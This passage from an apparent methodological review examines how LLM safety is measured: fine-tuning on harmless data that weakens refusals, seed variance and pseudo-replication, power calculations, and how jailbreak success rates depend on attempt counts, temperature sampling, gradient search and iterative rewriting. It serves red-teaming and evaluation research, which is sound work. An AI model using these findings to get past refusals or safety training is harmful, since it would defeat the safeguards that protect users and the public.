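When the researchers set how often a symbol occurred, the models' error on it fell as occurrences increased. When they only counted occurrences, the error rose until about 250 occurrences and then fell. From the counts alone, one would conclude that adding up to 250 examples makes a symbol harder to learn. The error rose because automata that rarely produce a symbol also tend to be easier to learn. These are toy languages, so the result doesn't show how large this bias is in safety research, but it does show that conditioning on observed counts can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

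The pretraining experiment by Li and colleagues varied the amount of 4chan text, but this did not isolate the effect of toxicity because 4chan also differs from ordinary web text in tone, length and subject. Since they kept the amount of clean text constant, the model with 25% 4chan text also trained on a third more text in total than the model with none. A closer test of their question would compare models trained on equal amounts of toxic and non-toxic posts from the same forum, matched for length and subject.

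### Does harmless data weaken safety?

Probably the best-known claim from fine-tuning experiments is that even harmless data weakens a model's safety. It goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass on Alpaca or on Dolly, another set of general instructions. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 5. The share of responses with the worst score rose as follows:

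| Model | Alpaca, before and after | Dolly, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% → 16.1% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% → 31.8% | 4.5% → 23.9% |

The columns are not fully comparable because Qi and colleagues used a different system prompt for each dataset. This is also why the original model has two starting values.

Besides the data, researchers who fine-tune a model must choose a learning rate (how far the parameters move at each step), a batch size and a prompt template (the fixed text that surrounds each user message). Qi and colleagues noticed that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety.

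Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argued that poor settings, rather than harmless data as such, cause much of the problem. They fine-tuned several small models on Dolly with common settings and again with settings they had tuned. They also tried keeping a running average of the parameters during training, which holds the model closer to its starting point. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were:

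| Test | Common settings | Tuned settings | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, direct harmful requests | 15.96% | 4.62% | 2.50% |
| ASR, jailbreak prompts | 57.50% | 48.85% | 37.25% |
| Score on harmless prompts | 80.48 | 74.76 | 80.00 |

On direct requests, better settings cut the ASR by about 70%. On jailbreaks, the tuned model still failed nearly half the time, but without a figure for the original model, it's impossible to say how much of that fine-tuning caused. Tuning also lowered the score on harmless prompts by almost 6 points, and by 5 to 9 points for the Qwen and Phi models in the same study. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the models becoming less useful in general. The running average is better evidence for Kim and colleagues' argument, because it cut the ASR further and left the Llama model's score on harmless prompts almost unchanged.

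Bad settings don't fully explain the original finding, however. Safety also fell in the main Llama runs of the 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, which used the officially recommended batch size of 128. Kim and colleagues describe their common settings as those of Qi and colleagues, but those settings have a batch size of 8 on each of two processors.

The data also matters. With the common settings, Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on ORCA, a third set of harmless instructions. The ASR on direct requests was 0% with 15,000 examples, roughly the size of Dolly, and 0.19% with 50,000. The ORCA models followed ordinary instructions better than the Dolly model did, so they probably didn't score as safe because they were broken. It's unclear why ORCA is different. It resembled a dataset of safety examples slightly more than Dolly and Alpaca did, but Kim and colleagues considered the resemblance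 far too weak to explain the result.

The prompt template can matter just as much. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, using several templates and three seeds for each. They then tested every version on 400 direct harmful requests, sometimes with a different template from the one used in training.

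| Template in training | Template in testing | ASR | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | Plain chat | 2.75% | 20.32% |
| Plain chat | Plain chat | 11.00% | 33.39% |
| Plain chat | Chat with safety instructions | 1.08% | 30.00% |
| Chat with safety instructions | Chat with safety instructions | 18.08% | 33.51% |
| Alpaca's template in chat form | Alpaca's template in chat form | 46.42% | 33.08% |

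All the fine-tuned models in the table were trained on the same mathematics problems, but their ASRs range from 1% to 46%. According to Lyu and colleagues, the template in the last row is the one Qi and colleagues had used, so the template may have made the original effect look larger. The direction of the effect is better supported, because safety fell with every template that was used for both training and testing.

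Lyu and colleagues recommend leaving the safety instructions out during fine-tuning and adding them when people use the model. This works well against direct requests but doesn't undo all the damage from fine-tuning. An automated attack succeeded 15% of the time against the model fine-tuned and used this way, compared with 2% against the original model with the same safety instructions.

### What the process of fine-tuning does by itself

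If almost any dataset can weaken refusals under the wrong settings, perhaps the content hardly matters and any change to the parameters does the damage. Kim and colleagues tested a similar idea by adding random noise to a model's parameters, without any training data. At a certain noise level the model's safety disappeared, while its general performance declined only slowly, so refusals seem more fragile than other abilities.

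Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used a different method to separate the effect of the training data's content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, once with the datasets' answers and once with the model's own answers. They repeated each run with five seeds, because results vary between seeds, and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. Training on the datasets' answers made the model substantially less safe. Training on its own answers reduced safety far less, and with the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer after one pass through the data than before fine-tuning.

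Fraser and colleagues conclude that new content, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning, is mainly responsible for the damage. The experiment does show that fine-tuning runs of the same length can do different amounts of damage. But a model fine-tuned on its own answers has little left to learn, so its parameters probably change less. Its own answers also keep its usual length, tone and format. Any of these could explain the difference in damage.

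More recent work still finds the effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks a model's parameters during fine-tuning on harmless data and reports that they drift step by step in directions associated with harmful behavior. On this account, both the direction and the size of the change matter, which would help explain why two harmless datasets can have such different effects under the same settings.

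In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) take the opposite position from Kim and colleagues and describe the loss of safety as an inevitable result of improving a model by fine-tuning. They derive theoretical limits for this loss that depend partly on how similar the datasets are. The two positions can be reconciled, because many ordinary training runs could still fall well short of the best possible combination of safety and capability. Kim and colleagues' results with a running average suggest that their ordinary runs did.

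The original observation holds, but in a weaker form than people often state. Fine-tuning on harmless data with common settings can make a model considerably less safe. The ORCA result is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that harmless data in general weakens safety. A percentage such as 16% applies to the particular combination of model, data, settings, template and test that produced it.

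### When a damaged model looks safe or unsafe

Fine-tuning can also change a model's ASR by damaging its ability to answer. If a model can no longer write a useful response, it may look safe because it can't help anyone do harm. It may also look unsafe because it no longer writes proper refusals. In the ASRs on direct requests that Kim and colleagues highlight, for instance, any response without a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot", counts as unsafe, so nonsense would count as a successful attack. (They also used GPT-4 as a judge, and it agreed that the tuned settings were safer.)

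In a June 2026 study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers have chosen their fine-tuning settings almost arbitrarily. They reason that someone who fine-tunes a model for real use picks the settings that make it best at its task, so a safety test should examine that version.

They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with one to eight billion parameters, on the five datasets listed earlier. For each model and dataset, they tried four settings of LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In each of the 80 training runs, they tested the model after each of five passes through the data. They measured accuracy on the task, the coherence of the text (by how well another language model could predict it), and responses to 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmarks. The main judge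 was Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to recognize harmful content.

The table below gives the share of responses that Llama Guard called harmful, for the original models and for the most accurate version after fine-tuning. (Alpaca is missing because it has no accuracy score.)

| Model | Original | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.39% | 11.23% | 10.76% | 10.65% | 17.14% |
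| Llama-8B | 5.11% | 6.93% | 3.62% | 6.51% | 7.78% |
| Qwen-4B | 27.01% | 8.46% | 14.15% | 48.74% | 5.18% |
| Qwen-8B | 6.80% | 7.03% | 5.71% | 35.76% | 7.10% |

In most cases fine-tuning changed the harmfulness rate by only a few points, and sometimes it made the model safer. The rate usually rose during the first one or two passes and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. A study that stops after one pass, as Qi and colleagues' main runs did, might therefore measure a model when its harmfulness is near its peak. But Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness stayed high or kept rising over five passes.

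The large increases in harmfulness rate for the two Qwen models after training on ARC are mostly an artifact. ARC had taught the models to answer with a single letter, and they kept doing so for harmful requests. Llama Guard classified many of these letters as unsafe. After training on BoolQ, a Llama-8B model answered a request for help covering up a killing with just the word "FALSE", which Llama Guard also classified as unsafe. Among the Qwen-4B versions, those that produced less coherent text had higher harmfulness rates.

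The same kind of damage may also explain some of the improvements. Qwen-4B's harmfulness rate fell from 27% to 5% after training on BoolQ, which taught it to answer "True" or "False". The model may have become better at refusing, or its answers may have become too short to be harmful, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

A test of accuracy on the training task would not have revealed this, because Qwen-4B's accuracy on ARC rose from 78% to 87% while its answers to open questions became incoherent. Researchers need to test an ability that the fine-tuning might have damaged, such as writing a coherent paragraph, as well as the one it was meant to improve.

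The conclusion also depended on the benchmark, even for models that still wrote proper answers. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B produced far fewer harmful responses than the original model on the 440 basic requests of SORRY-Bench, but more on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 requests selected because their intent was clearly harmful. The model, the training and the judge were the same in both tests. A paper that used only one of these benchmarks could have reported that mathematics training makes models safer or less safe, depending on which one it used.

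For Llama-1B trained on Alpaca, the trend depended on the definition of a bad response. Between the first and fifth passes through the data, the share of harmful responses fell, but the share of responses that complied with unsafe requests rose. A model can comply with an unsafe request without harming anyone, for example by giving general or useless information.

Remedies also need to be judged on capability. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a model after fine-tuning to preserve its refusals. For Llama-8B and GSM8K, the safest SafeLoRA version had a harmfulness rate of 2.50%, compared with 6.93% for ordinary fine-tuning. But it lost most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning, scoring 49.73%, compared with 45.94% for the original model and 68.46% for ordinary fine-tuning. Another SafeLoRA version scored 67.78% with a harmfulness rate of 3.18%. It is clearly the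 better model, but it would rank second on safety alone.

These results come from small models, English prompts and one fine-tuning method, but they show that a change in measured safety can have little to do with a model's willingness to cause harm. If knowledge helps small models refuse plain harmful requests, as the correlation Wang and colleagues found might suggest, then fine-tuning that makes a model forget things could also make it less safe without directly affecting its safety training.

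### Controls that separate the explanations

An experiment that tests the effect of toxic data, or of any other kind of data, should match answer length and the number of training steps across datasets, but this isn't always possible. When Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning from their mathematics solutions, the examples got shorter. Training longer on the shorter examples would have equalized the total amount of text, but the model would then have seen each example more often. In such cases it makes sense to run the experiment once with equal steps and once with equal text, and see whether the effect appears both times.

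A neutral dataset helps to separate the effect of the property from the effect of fine-tuning at all:

ASR(toxic) − ASR(original) = [ASR(neutral) − ASR(original)] + [ASR(toxic) − ASR(neutral)]

The first bracket is the effect of fine-tuning without the property, and the second is what the property adds, provided the datasets match in everything else. The choice of neutral dataset can determine the result. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with common settings, the attack success rate (ASR) was 15.96% after fine-tuning on Dolly, 18.46% after Alpaca and 0% after the smaller ORCA set. Dolly therefore raises the ASR by 16 points compared with ORCA but lowers it by 2.5 points compared with Alpaca. A researcher might reasonably use any of these harmless instruction datasets as a control, so one neutral dataset is not enough.

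Researchers should also train on each dataset with a range of learning rates, batch sizes and templates, because a single shared setting may suit one dataset and be far too aggressive for another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues choose the setting for each dataset by performance on the task, before looking at safety. If the toxic dataset produces a less safe model only at a learning rate that nobody would choose for it, the finding has little practical importance.

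Finally, every model needs a capability test that includes harmless open-ended requests. A model that refuses these as well as harmful ones has become less helpful in general, and a model that answers them with a single letter shouldn't count as either safe or unsafe.

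## Too few training runs

Suppose a researcher trains one model on a toxic dataset and another on a neutral one. The datasets match in source and length, both models train for the same number of steps with settings that suit both datasets, and both still write coherent answers. The model trained on toxic text has an attack success rate (ASR) 5 points higher. The toxicity may have caused this difference, but so may random variation between runs, because each run starts from different random weights and goes through the data in a different order. Two models are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

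Attacking both models with another thousand prompts would measure them more precisely, but it wouldn't show how the next model trained on the toxic dataset would behave. For a claim about training, each training run is one independent observation, and this researcher has one run per dataset.

### What counts as one case

Biologists face the same problem when they take many measurements from a few animals. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* explains that if an experimenter takes two blood samples from each of twenty rats, the sample size is still twenty. The sample size is the number of experimental units, and *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines a unit as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment. In a study of pretraining data, the treatment is the dataset. A researcher can choose a dataset for a training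 run but not for a single prompt or response, so a model that answers 10,000 prompts is one unit with 10,000 observations.

Pseudo-replication means counting repeated measurements of the same unit as independent cases. Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, warns that it produces more false positives and can lead researchers to apply their conclusions to the wrong population. In jailbreak studies, this means presenting a finding about one model's responses as a fact about all models trained on the same data.

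The mistake is common even where regulators give clear guidance. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, took a random sample of animal studies in which researchers treated the parents and examined the offspring. Only 22% of the studies replicated the right unit. Another 46% contained pseudo-replication, and the rest gave too little information to judge. In the same way, someone who pretrains one language model on toxic text and then fine-tunes ten copies of it has treated one parent and measured ten offspring.

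The right unit of analysis depends on the question. A company deciding whether to release a finished model wants to know about that model, so collecting more responses helps. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports tests of four models on 876 harmful prompts, under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words). Depending on the model, the decision whether to refuse changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts. Averaging several responses per prompt reduces this noise, but it doesn't reduce the differences between training runs.

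### Pretraining on the same data three times

Chang and colleagues measured those differences using models for which most of the computation had already been done. DataDecide, a public collection of base models, includes three one-billion-parameter models for each of 25 pretraining datasets, which Chang and colleagues call data recipes. The datasets differ in where the text came from and how the developers filtered it. The three models for each dataset had the same length of training and differ only in their seed.

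The researchers safety-trained two copies of each base model, varying only the order of the examples, for a total of 150 models. Any two of these models share a pretraining run, only a dataset, or neither, so they could see how much each kind of sharing affects which jailbreak prompts work on a model.

| The two models share | Correlation across prompts | A prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other | A lead of 10–20 points between two attacks reverses |
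|---|---|---|---|
| A pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Only the dataset | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

("Reliably" means at least nine times in ten.) In every column, most of the change comes with a new pretraining run, and a new dataset adds little. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the dataset would matter at least as much as the run. The ranking of attacks is just as unstable. Out of 91 attack templates, the same one was most successful on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

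The pattern of failures is specific enough to identify a model's pretraining run. Given a model's failure rates on all the prompts, the researchers picked out the other copy of its pretraining run from 75 candidates every time. With 50 random prompts, they succeeded 98% of the time. They identified the dataset correctly for only 24 of 50 models.

Reusing the seed hardly made the pretrained models more alike. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed, and the three models correlated with one another at 0.844 on average. Runs with different seeds reached 0.814 on the same dataset, and copies of a single run reached 0.985. Tiny differences in how the chips carry out the arithmetic were enough to make the runs diverge, and in a separate check the weights already differed after the first training step. Safety training was far more repeatable. Rerunning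 it on the same base model with the same seed produced a model that broke on practically the same prompts.

Most studies focus more on how often a model breaks than on which prompts break it, and a single training run can be misleading there too. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of two datasets, ranked the two by average attack success rate (ASR), and checked the ranking against the averages of all six models per dataset. The single models gave the opposite order in 23.4% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The order was wrong 45% of the time for datasets less than a point apart, but almost always right for datasets at least 8 points apart.

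### How much the data explains

The same experiment contains good evidence that data matters. The dataset accounted for an estimated 49% of the variance in ASR, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety examples. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that pretraining data is irrelevant to safety.

The 49% is uncertain, and not only because of its wide interval. With a different automated judge, the dataset's share fell to 23% and the pretraining run's rose to 49%. The estimate also depends heavily on one unusual dataset, for which DataDecide's developers kept only the top 3% of documents according to a quality filter. Models trained on it had an average ASR of 66%, compared with 58% for the next highest dataset. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that without this dataset, the share would drop from about half to under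 a third. Ordinary variations in web text seem to have small effects on the ASR, with larger effects from the occasional unusual dataset.

Safety data made a much bigger difference. Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training for some of the base models, replacing the safety examples with the same number from other public sources. On the main dataset, the average attack success rate fell from 49% to 25%, a drop clearly larger than the variation between runs. The new examples also changed which prompts broke a model, and by more than a new pretraining run did. The claim that the run matters more than the data therefore holds only among models with the same safety training.

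The models were also small and came from a single collection. Larger models might vary less from run to run. The correlation between runs on the main dataset was 0.784 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.770 for 300 million and 0.814 for one billion, a trend too weak to extrapolate from. Testing this further would be expensive.

The automated judge also overstated how often attacks succeeded, because it mistook many refusals for compliance. It put the average attack success rate at 52.8%, which an audit with human labels corrected to 27.8%. The judge's errors probably didn't create the main result. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models, copies of one pretraining run still agreed more closely (0.635) than different runs did (0.479).

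### How many runs a comparison needs

Chang and colleagues split the variation in ASR by source and report each part as a standard deviation, in percentage points on the judge's scale.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Dataset | 3.5 |
| Pretraining run | 2.7 |
| Order of safety examples | 2.1 |
| Random choice of words in the responses | 0.15 |

The last number is tiny because each model gave about 64,000 responses. If a researcher estimates a dataset's average ASR from one model, the other sources of noise combine to a standard error of √(2.7² + 2.1²), which is 3.44 points when calculated from the unrounded values. Even with infinitely many responses, the standard error would still be 3.44 to two decimal places.

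This is enough to calculate the power of a comparison, meaning the chance that it gives a statistically significant result when a real difference of a certain size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With n runs per dataset, the difference between two datasets has a standard error of

3.44 × √(2/n)

For one run each, that is 4.86 points. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 times as large, or 9.5 points. Suppose the true difference is 5 points, which is slightly more than two of these datasets typically differ by. Then

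power ≈ Φ(5/4.86 − 1.96) = Φ(−0.93) ≈ 18%

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. More than four times out of five, the study would miss a real effect. For 80% power, the number of runs per dataset has to be

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3.44² / 5² ≈ 7.4

so the researcher needs eight. (It's more like nine if the researcher also has to estimate the spread from those runs.) The same calculation for other cases gives:

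| Runs per dataset | True difference of 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 18% | 54% |
| 2 | 9% | 31% | 83% |
| 3 | 11% | 43% | 95% |
| 5 | 15% | 63% | over 99% |
| 8 | 21% | 83% | over 99% |

A study can detect large effects with few runs. With one run per dataset, it has 80% power to detect a difference of about 14 points, which is how far the unusual dataset lies above the average of all 25. Even eight runs per dataset are far too few to detect differences of a couple of points.

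Low power also distorts the results that are significant. If the true difference is 5 points and only differences above 9.5 points reach significance, every significant result in the right direction will be more than 1.9 times the true difference. Journals and readers prefer significant results, so published effects will tend to be exaggerated.

A researcher with one run per dataset can't see this problem in the data, because comparing two models trained on different datasets doesn't show how much models trained on the same dataset would differ. Calculating the standard error from the number of responses instead is pseudo-replication. With 64,000 responses per model, that standard error is 0.2 points, so a difference of 0.55 points between two models looks significant. But two single runs on equally safe datasets would differ by more than that about 91% of the time, while the test is supposed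 to raise a false alarm only 5% of the time.

The noise in other model families may be smaller or larger than 3.44 points, but that figure helps in judging small gaps between released models. Krishna and colleagues found that reasoning models had an ASR 3 points lower on average across three pairs. If released models vary from run to run as much as these small ones do, the average gap over three pairs has a standard error of 2.8 points from training randomness alone.

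### Where to spend the computing time

Training takes far more computing time than generating responses, which helps explain why researchers collect more responses instead of training more models. For a one-billion-parameter model, Chang and colleagues needed about 745 hours on a single specialised chip for a pretraining run, 30 for the safety training, and 2 to generate and judge the responses. Eight runs for each of two datasets would take more than 12,000 hours. For seven-billion-parameter models, they cite another group's pretraining runs, which took about 15,000 hours each on an older type of chip.

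Researchers can save compute by pretraining once and repeating only the safety training, but this helps only a little. Safety-training one base model four times instead of once lowers the standard error from 3.44 to 2.93 points. Two base models, each safety-trained once, lower it to 2.43, and three lower it to 1.99. Repeating the safety training on one base model can't bring the standard error below 2.7 points, because every copy shares the random variation from the same pretraining run. *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* gives the general rule, which is to add independent units once there are enough observations per unit to measure the variation within it.

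Copies are useful alongside additional pretraining runs. Given the computing requirements above, six base models with four copies each would give slightly more power to detect a 5-point difference than eight base models with one copy each, and would take about 16% less computing time. When a public collection such as DataDecide already has several pretraining runs for each dataset, outside researchers need to run only the later stages.

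### Repeating a fine-tuning run

Relying on a single run is harder to justify in studies of fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equal-sized subset of Alpaca. They used five seeds for each of the four combinations of model and dataset, and tested the models after each of five passes through the data.

Llama fine-tuned for four passes through Dolly fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, even though the data and settings were identical. This was the widest gap among many settings, so the usual gap is smaller. Two groups that each trained one such model could have published results 9 points apart, and a group testing a safety measure might have credited the measure with the difference. Part of the gap came from randomness in the responses, since Fraser and colleagues found that even five tests of a single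 fine-tuned model gave noticeably different scores.

In all four combinations, fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful, and that finding doesn't depend on a lucky seed. A smaller effect in the same study is less secure. The Llama models were more harmful on average when their words were sampled more randomly, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one fine-tuned model might have concluded the opposite.

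The five seeds support a claim about fine-tuning these particular models on these datasets. For the broader claim that fine-tuning makes language models less safe, the sample size is two, because the seeds only repeat the measurement on the same two base models. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned a third model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and it became less harmful, which shows how little five seeds on one model reveal about another. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards during or after fine-tuning. That is a reasonable guess, but outsiders can't check it.

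How much the seed matters also depends on the measurement. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of training the same eight-billion-parameter model to refuse. The rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds. The gap reached 8 points on a test of whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. A study with enough runs for the first measurement could therefore have far too few for the second.

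The analysis itself is simple once someone has trained the models. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends summarizing each independent run by one number and doing the statistics on those numbers. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) follows this approach in comparing two ways of labelling data for safety training. The models produced thousands of responses, but the interval rests on five differences, one for each seed:

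average difference ± 2.776 × s/√5

Here s is the standard deviation of the five differences. The multiplier is 2.776 rather than 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. An interval like this is usually much wider than one based on the responses, but it is the right one for a claim about the training method.

### Models from the same family

Comparisons of released models have a related problem. Because models from one family have so much in common, the second Qwen model in a study adds less information than the first. The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the related ones. If a study has n models in families of m models each, and the outcomes of two models from the same family have a correlation of r, then

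effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

When r = 0, every model counts in full. When r = 1, the models in a family are interchangeable, so the formula gives n/m, the number of families.

Among the 150 models, for a given dataset, the pretraining run accounts for 2.7² of the variance in ASR and the order of the safety examples for 2.1², so two copies of the same base model have a correlation of 2.7² / (2.7² + 2.1²) = 0.62. Four copies therefore give as much information as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.62), or about 1.4, independent models. This is consistent with the standard error falling only from 3.44 to 2.93.

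*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* covers 32 models in thirteen families, or about 2.5 per family. The correlation within these families (r) is unknown, so applying the formula requires assuming a value. If r is 0.5, the effective sample size is 32 / (1 + 1.46 × 0.5), or roughly 18. It would be about 25 for r = 0.2 and 15 for r = 0.8. The formula assumes families of equal size, and unequal sizes lower the result further.

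An effective sample size of 18 describes how precisely we can estimate an overall average from the 32 models. It is too high for a property that varies only *between* families, such as a company's approach to safety training, if the company uses it for all its models. Testing a second model from the same company averages out the peculiarities of the first, but doesn't add another company to the comparison. For such a property there are at most thirteen cases, and possibly fewer, because the distilled DeepSeek-R1 family descends from Qwen and Llama, which are also on the list.

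Suppose seven of the thirteen families have a property that shifts the ASR by one standard deviation of the differences between families. A test that treats each family as one case would detect this shift a little over a third of the time. Someone who treated the 32 models as independent would expect to detect it nearly 80% of the time, and would wrongly take a null result as good evidence that the property doesn't matter.

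Similarity between models in the same family helps when researchers study a property that varies *within* families. If they compare a reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same family, whatever the two share cancels out in the difference between their ASRs. The variance of that difference is 2σ²(1 − r), where σ² is the variance of a single model's ASR. With r = 0.8, this is a fifth of the variance for two unrelated models. A few matched pairs can therefore be more informative than many unmatched models. However, each pair still contributes only one difference, and researchers can't tell from one or two companies' models what the same training would do elsewhere.

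## The choice of attacks and requests

Suppose a researcher trains eight models on toxic text and eight on neutral text, and the toxic group has a clearly higher attack success rate (ASR). With that many runs, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researcher measured it with one attack suite, and another might show a smaller gap, no gap, or a reversed one.

### What the percentage estimates

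Chouldechova and colleagues specify the estimand behind an ASR with a "probabilistic threat model", which has three parts:

M = (s, D, C)

Here s is the success criterion, D is the distribution of harmful requests (which ones attackers make and how often), and C stands for the conditions of the attack. In practice, studies use a judge in place of s and a list of requests in place of D.

Researchers also have to decide how to combine several attempts at the same request. Despite its name, an ASR is usually the share of *requests* for which an attack succeeded, and studies differ in how many attempts they allow per request. With n attempts, the estimand is

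αₙ = Pr(at least one of n responses to a request from D meets s)

Chouldechova and colleagues say that two ASRs have conceptual coherence if it makes sense to compare their estimands. This doesn't depend on sample size, because even someone who knew α₁ for one model and α₁₀₀ for another exactly couldn't tell which model was safer. So to estimate the effect of a training property, researchers have to keep s, D, C and n the same for the models with and without it. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* doesn't do this in its ranking, because it tested hybrid models under more attack settings than the others.

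### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts matters more than one might expect. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

More attempts per request can also reverse which model appears safer. Suppose model A always complies with 10% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 2% chance of complying with any harmful request on each attempt.

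| Attempts per request | ASR of model A | ASR of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% |

Model A looks five times worse than model B with one attempt per request, but B looks almost nine times worse than A with 100. Both comparisons are correct. The first applies when people ask once, and the second when someone runs a script overnight. If a training method turned a model like A into one like B, researchers would conclude that it made the model much safer if they tried each request once, and much less safe if they tried each one 100 times.

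The reversal happens because the ASR after n attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over all requests, where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. Requests with p = 0 never add anything, however often the attacker tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the spread of p across requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large n, the share of requests that still hold out is then approximately

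c × n⁻ᵃ

where c and a depend on the shape of the distribution. The exponent a is small when many requests have a p very close to 0. If a is 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve the share that holds out. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method that takes each request's observed success rate at face value.

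They also found a real reversal between two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Random perturbation of the text did worse than a specially trained attack model at one attempt, but overtook it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, random perturbation had reached 93% and the attack model 75%. The ranking of two models can also reverse. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training, using an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request. The original resisted better when the attacker used little computing power, and the safety-trained version resisted better beyond a certain amount.

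Some published comparisons give one attack more attempts than another. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proposed attacking models by varying the settings that control how they choose words. Against Llama-2-13B-Chat, they reported an attack success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for a gradient-based search, which uses the model's internals to find a prompt that works. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that the new attack had 392 responses per request (eight for each of 49 settings), from which a scoring model picked the most promising. The search had only one response per request, taken after its 500th step. It would have been fairer to count 392 of the search's 500 intermediate prompts as attempts.

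Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment with 49 responses for every request and setting. When they counted one response per request, the attack success rate for the 13-billion-parameter model stayed around 20% under nearly all settings and rose only at the highest temperatures. When they counted the best of 49, it rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures had lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough for at least one of 49 attempts to succeed. Much of the original attack's success therefore came from the number of attempts.

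Unmodified requests can often succeed if they are repeated enough times. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, with about 50 attempts per request, but gave the unmodified requests only one attempt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the same 160 requests 50 times each at a very high temperature, the attack success rate was 83%. In the original comparison, the best of the 17 methods reached 88%, and most stayed below 60%.

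The two figures come from different judges, so the comparison is rough. A very high temperature also tends to make text less coherent, and a judge may score rambling as compliance. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which repeated plain requests succeeded 100% of the time when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, 50% with a language model as judge, and an estimated 42% in an informal review by hand. More than half of the success measured by refusal phrases could be an artifact, but 42% is still a high rate without any jailbreak.

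### Effects that depend on the type of attack

A training property can make a model safer against one type of attack and less safe against another, which statisticians call an interaction. Ehghaghi and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence. They attacked ten models with a gradient-based search, with iterative rewriting by another model, and with fixed templates that wrap around the request. The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests that succeeded within ten attempts.

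| Change in training | Gradient-based search | Iterative rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safety training (Qwen3-4B) | 36% → 67% | 98% → 75% | 86% → 83% |
| From 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (Qwen2.5) | 99% → 73% | 99% → 97% | 99% → 94% |
| Preference training after supervised fine-tuning (Tulu 3) | 31% → 52% | 42% → 75% | 50% → 67% |

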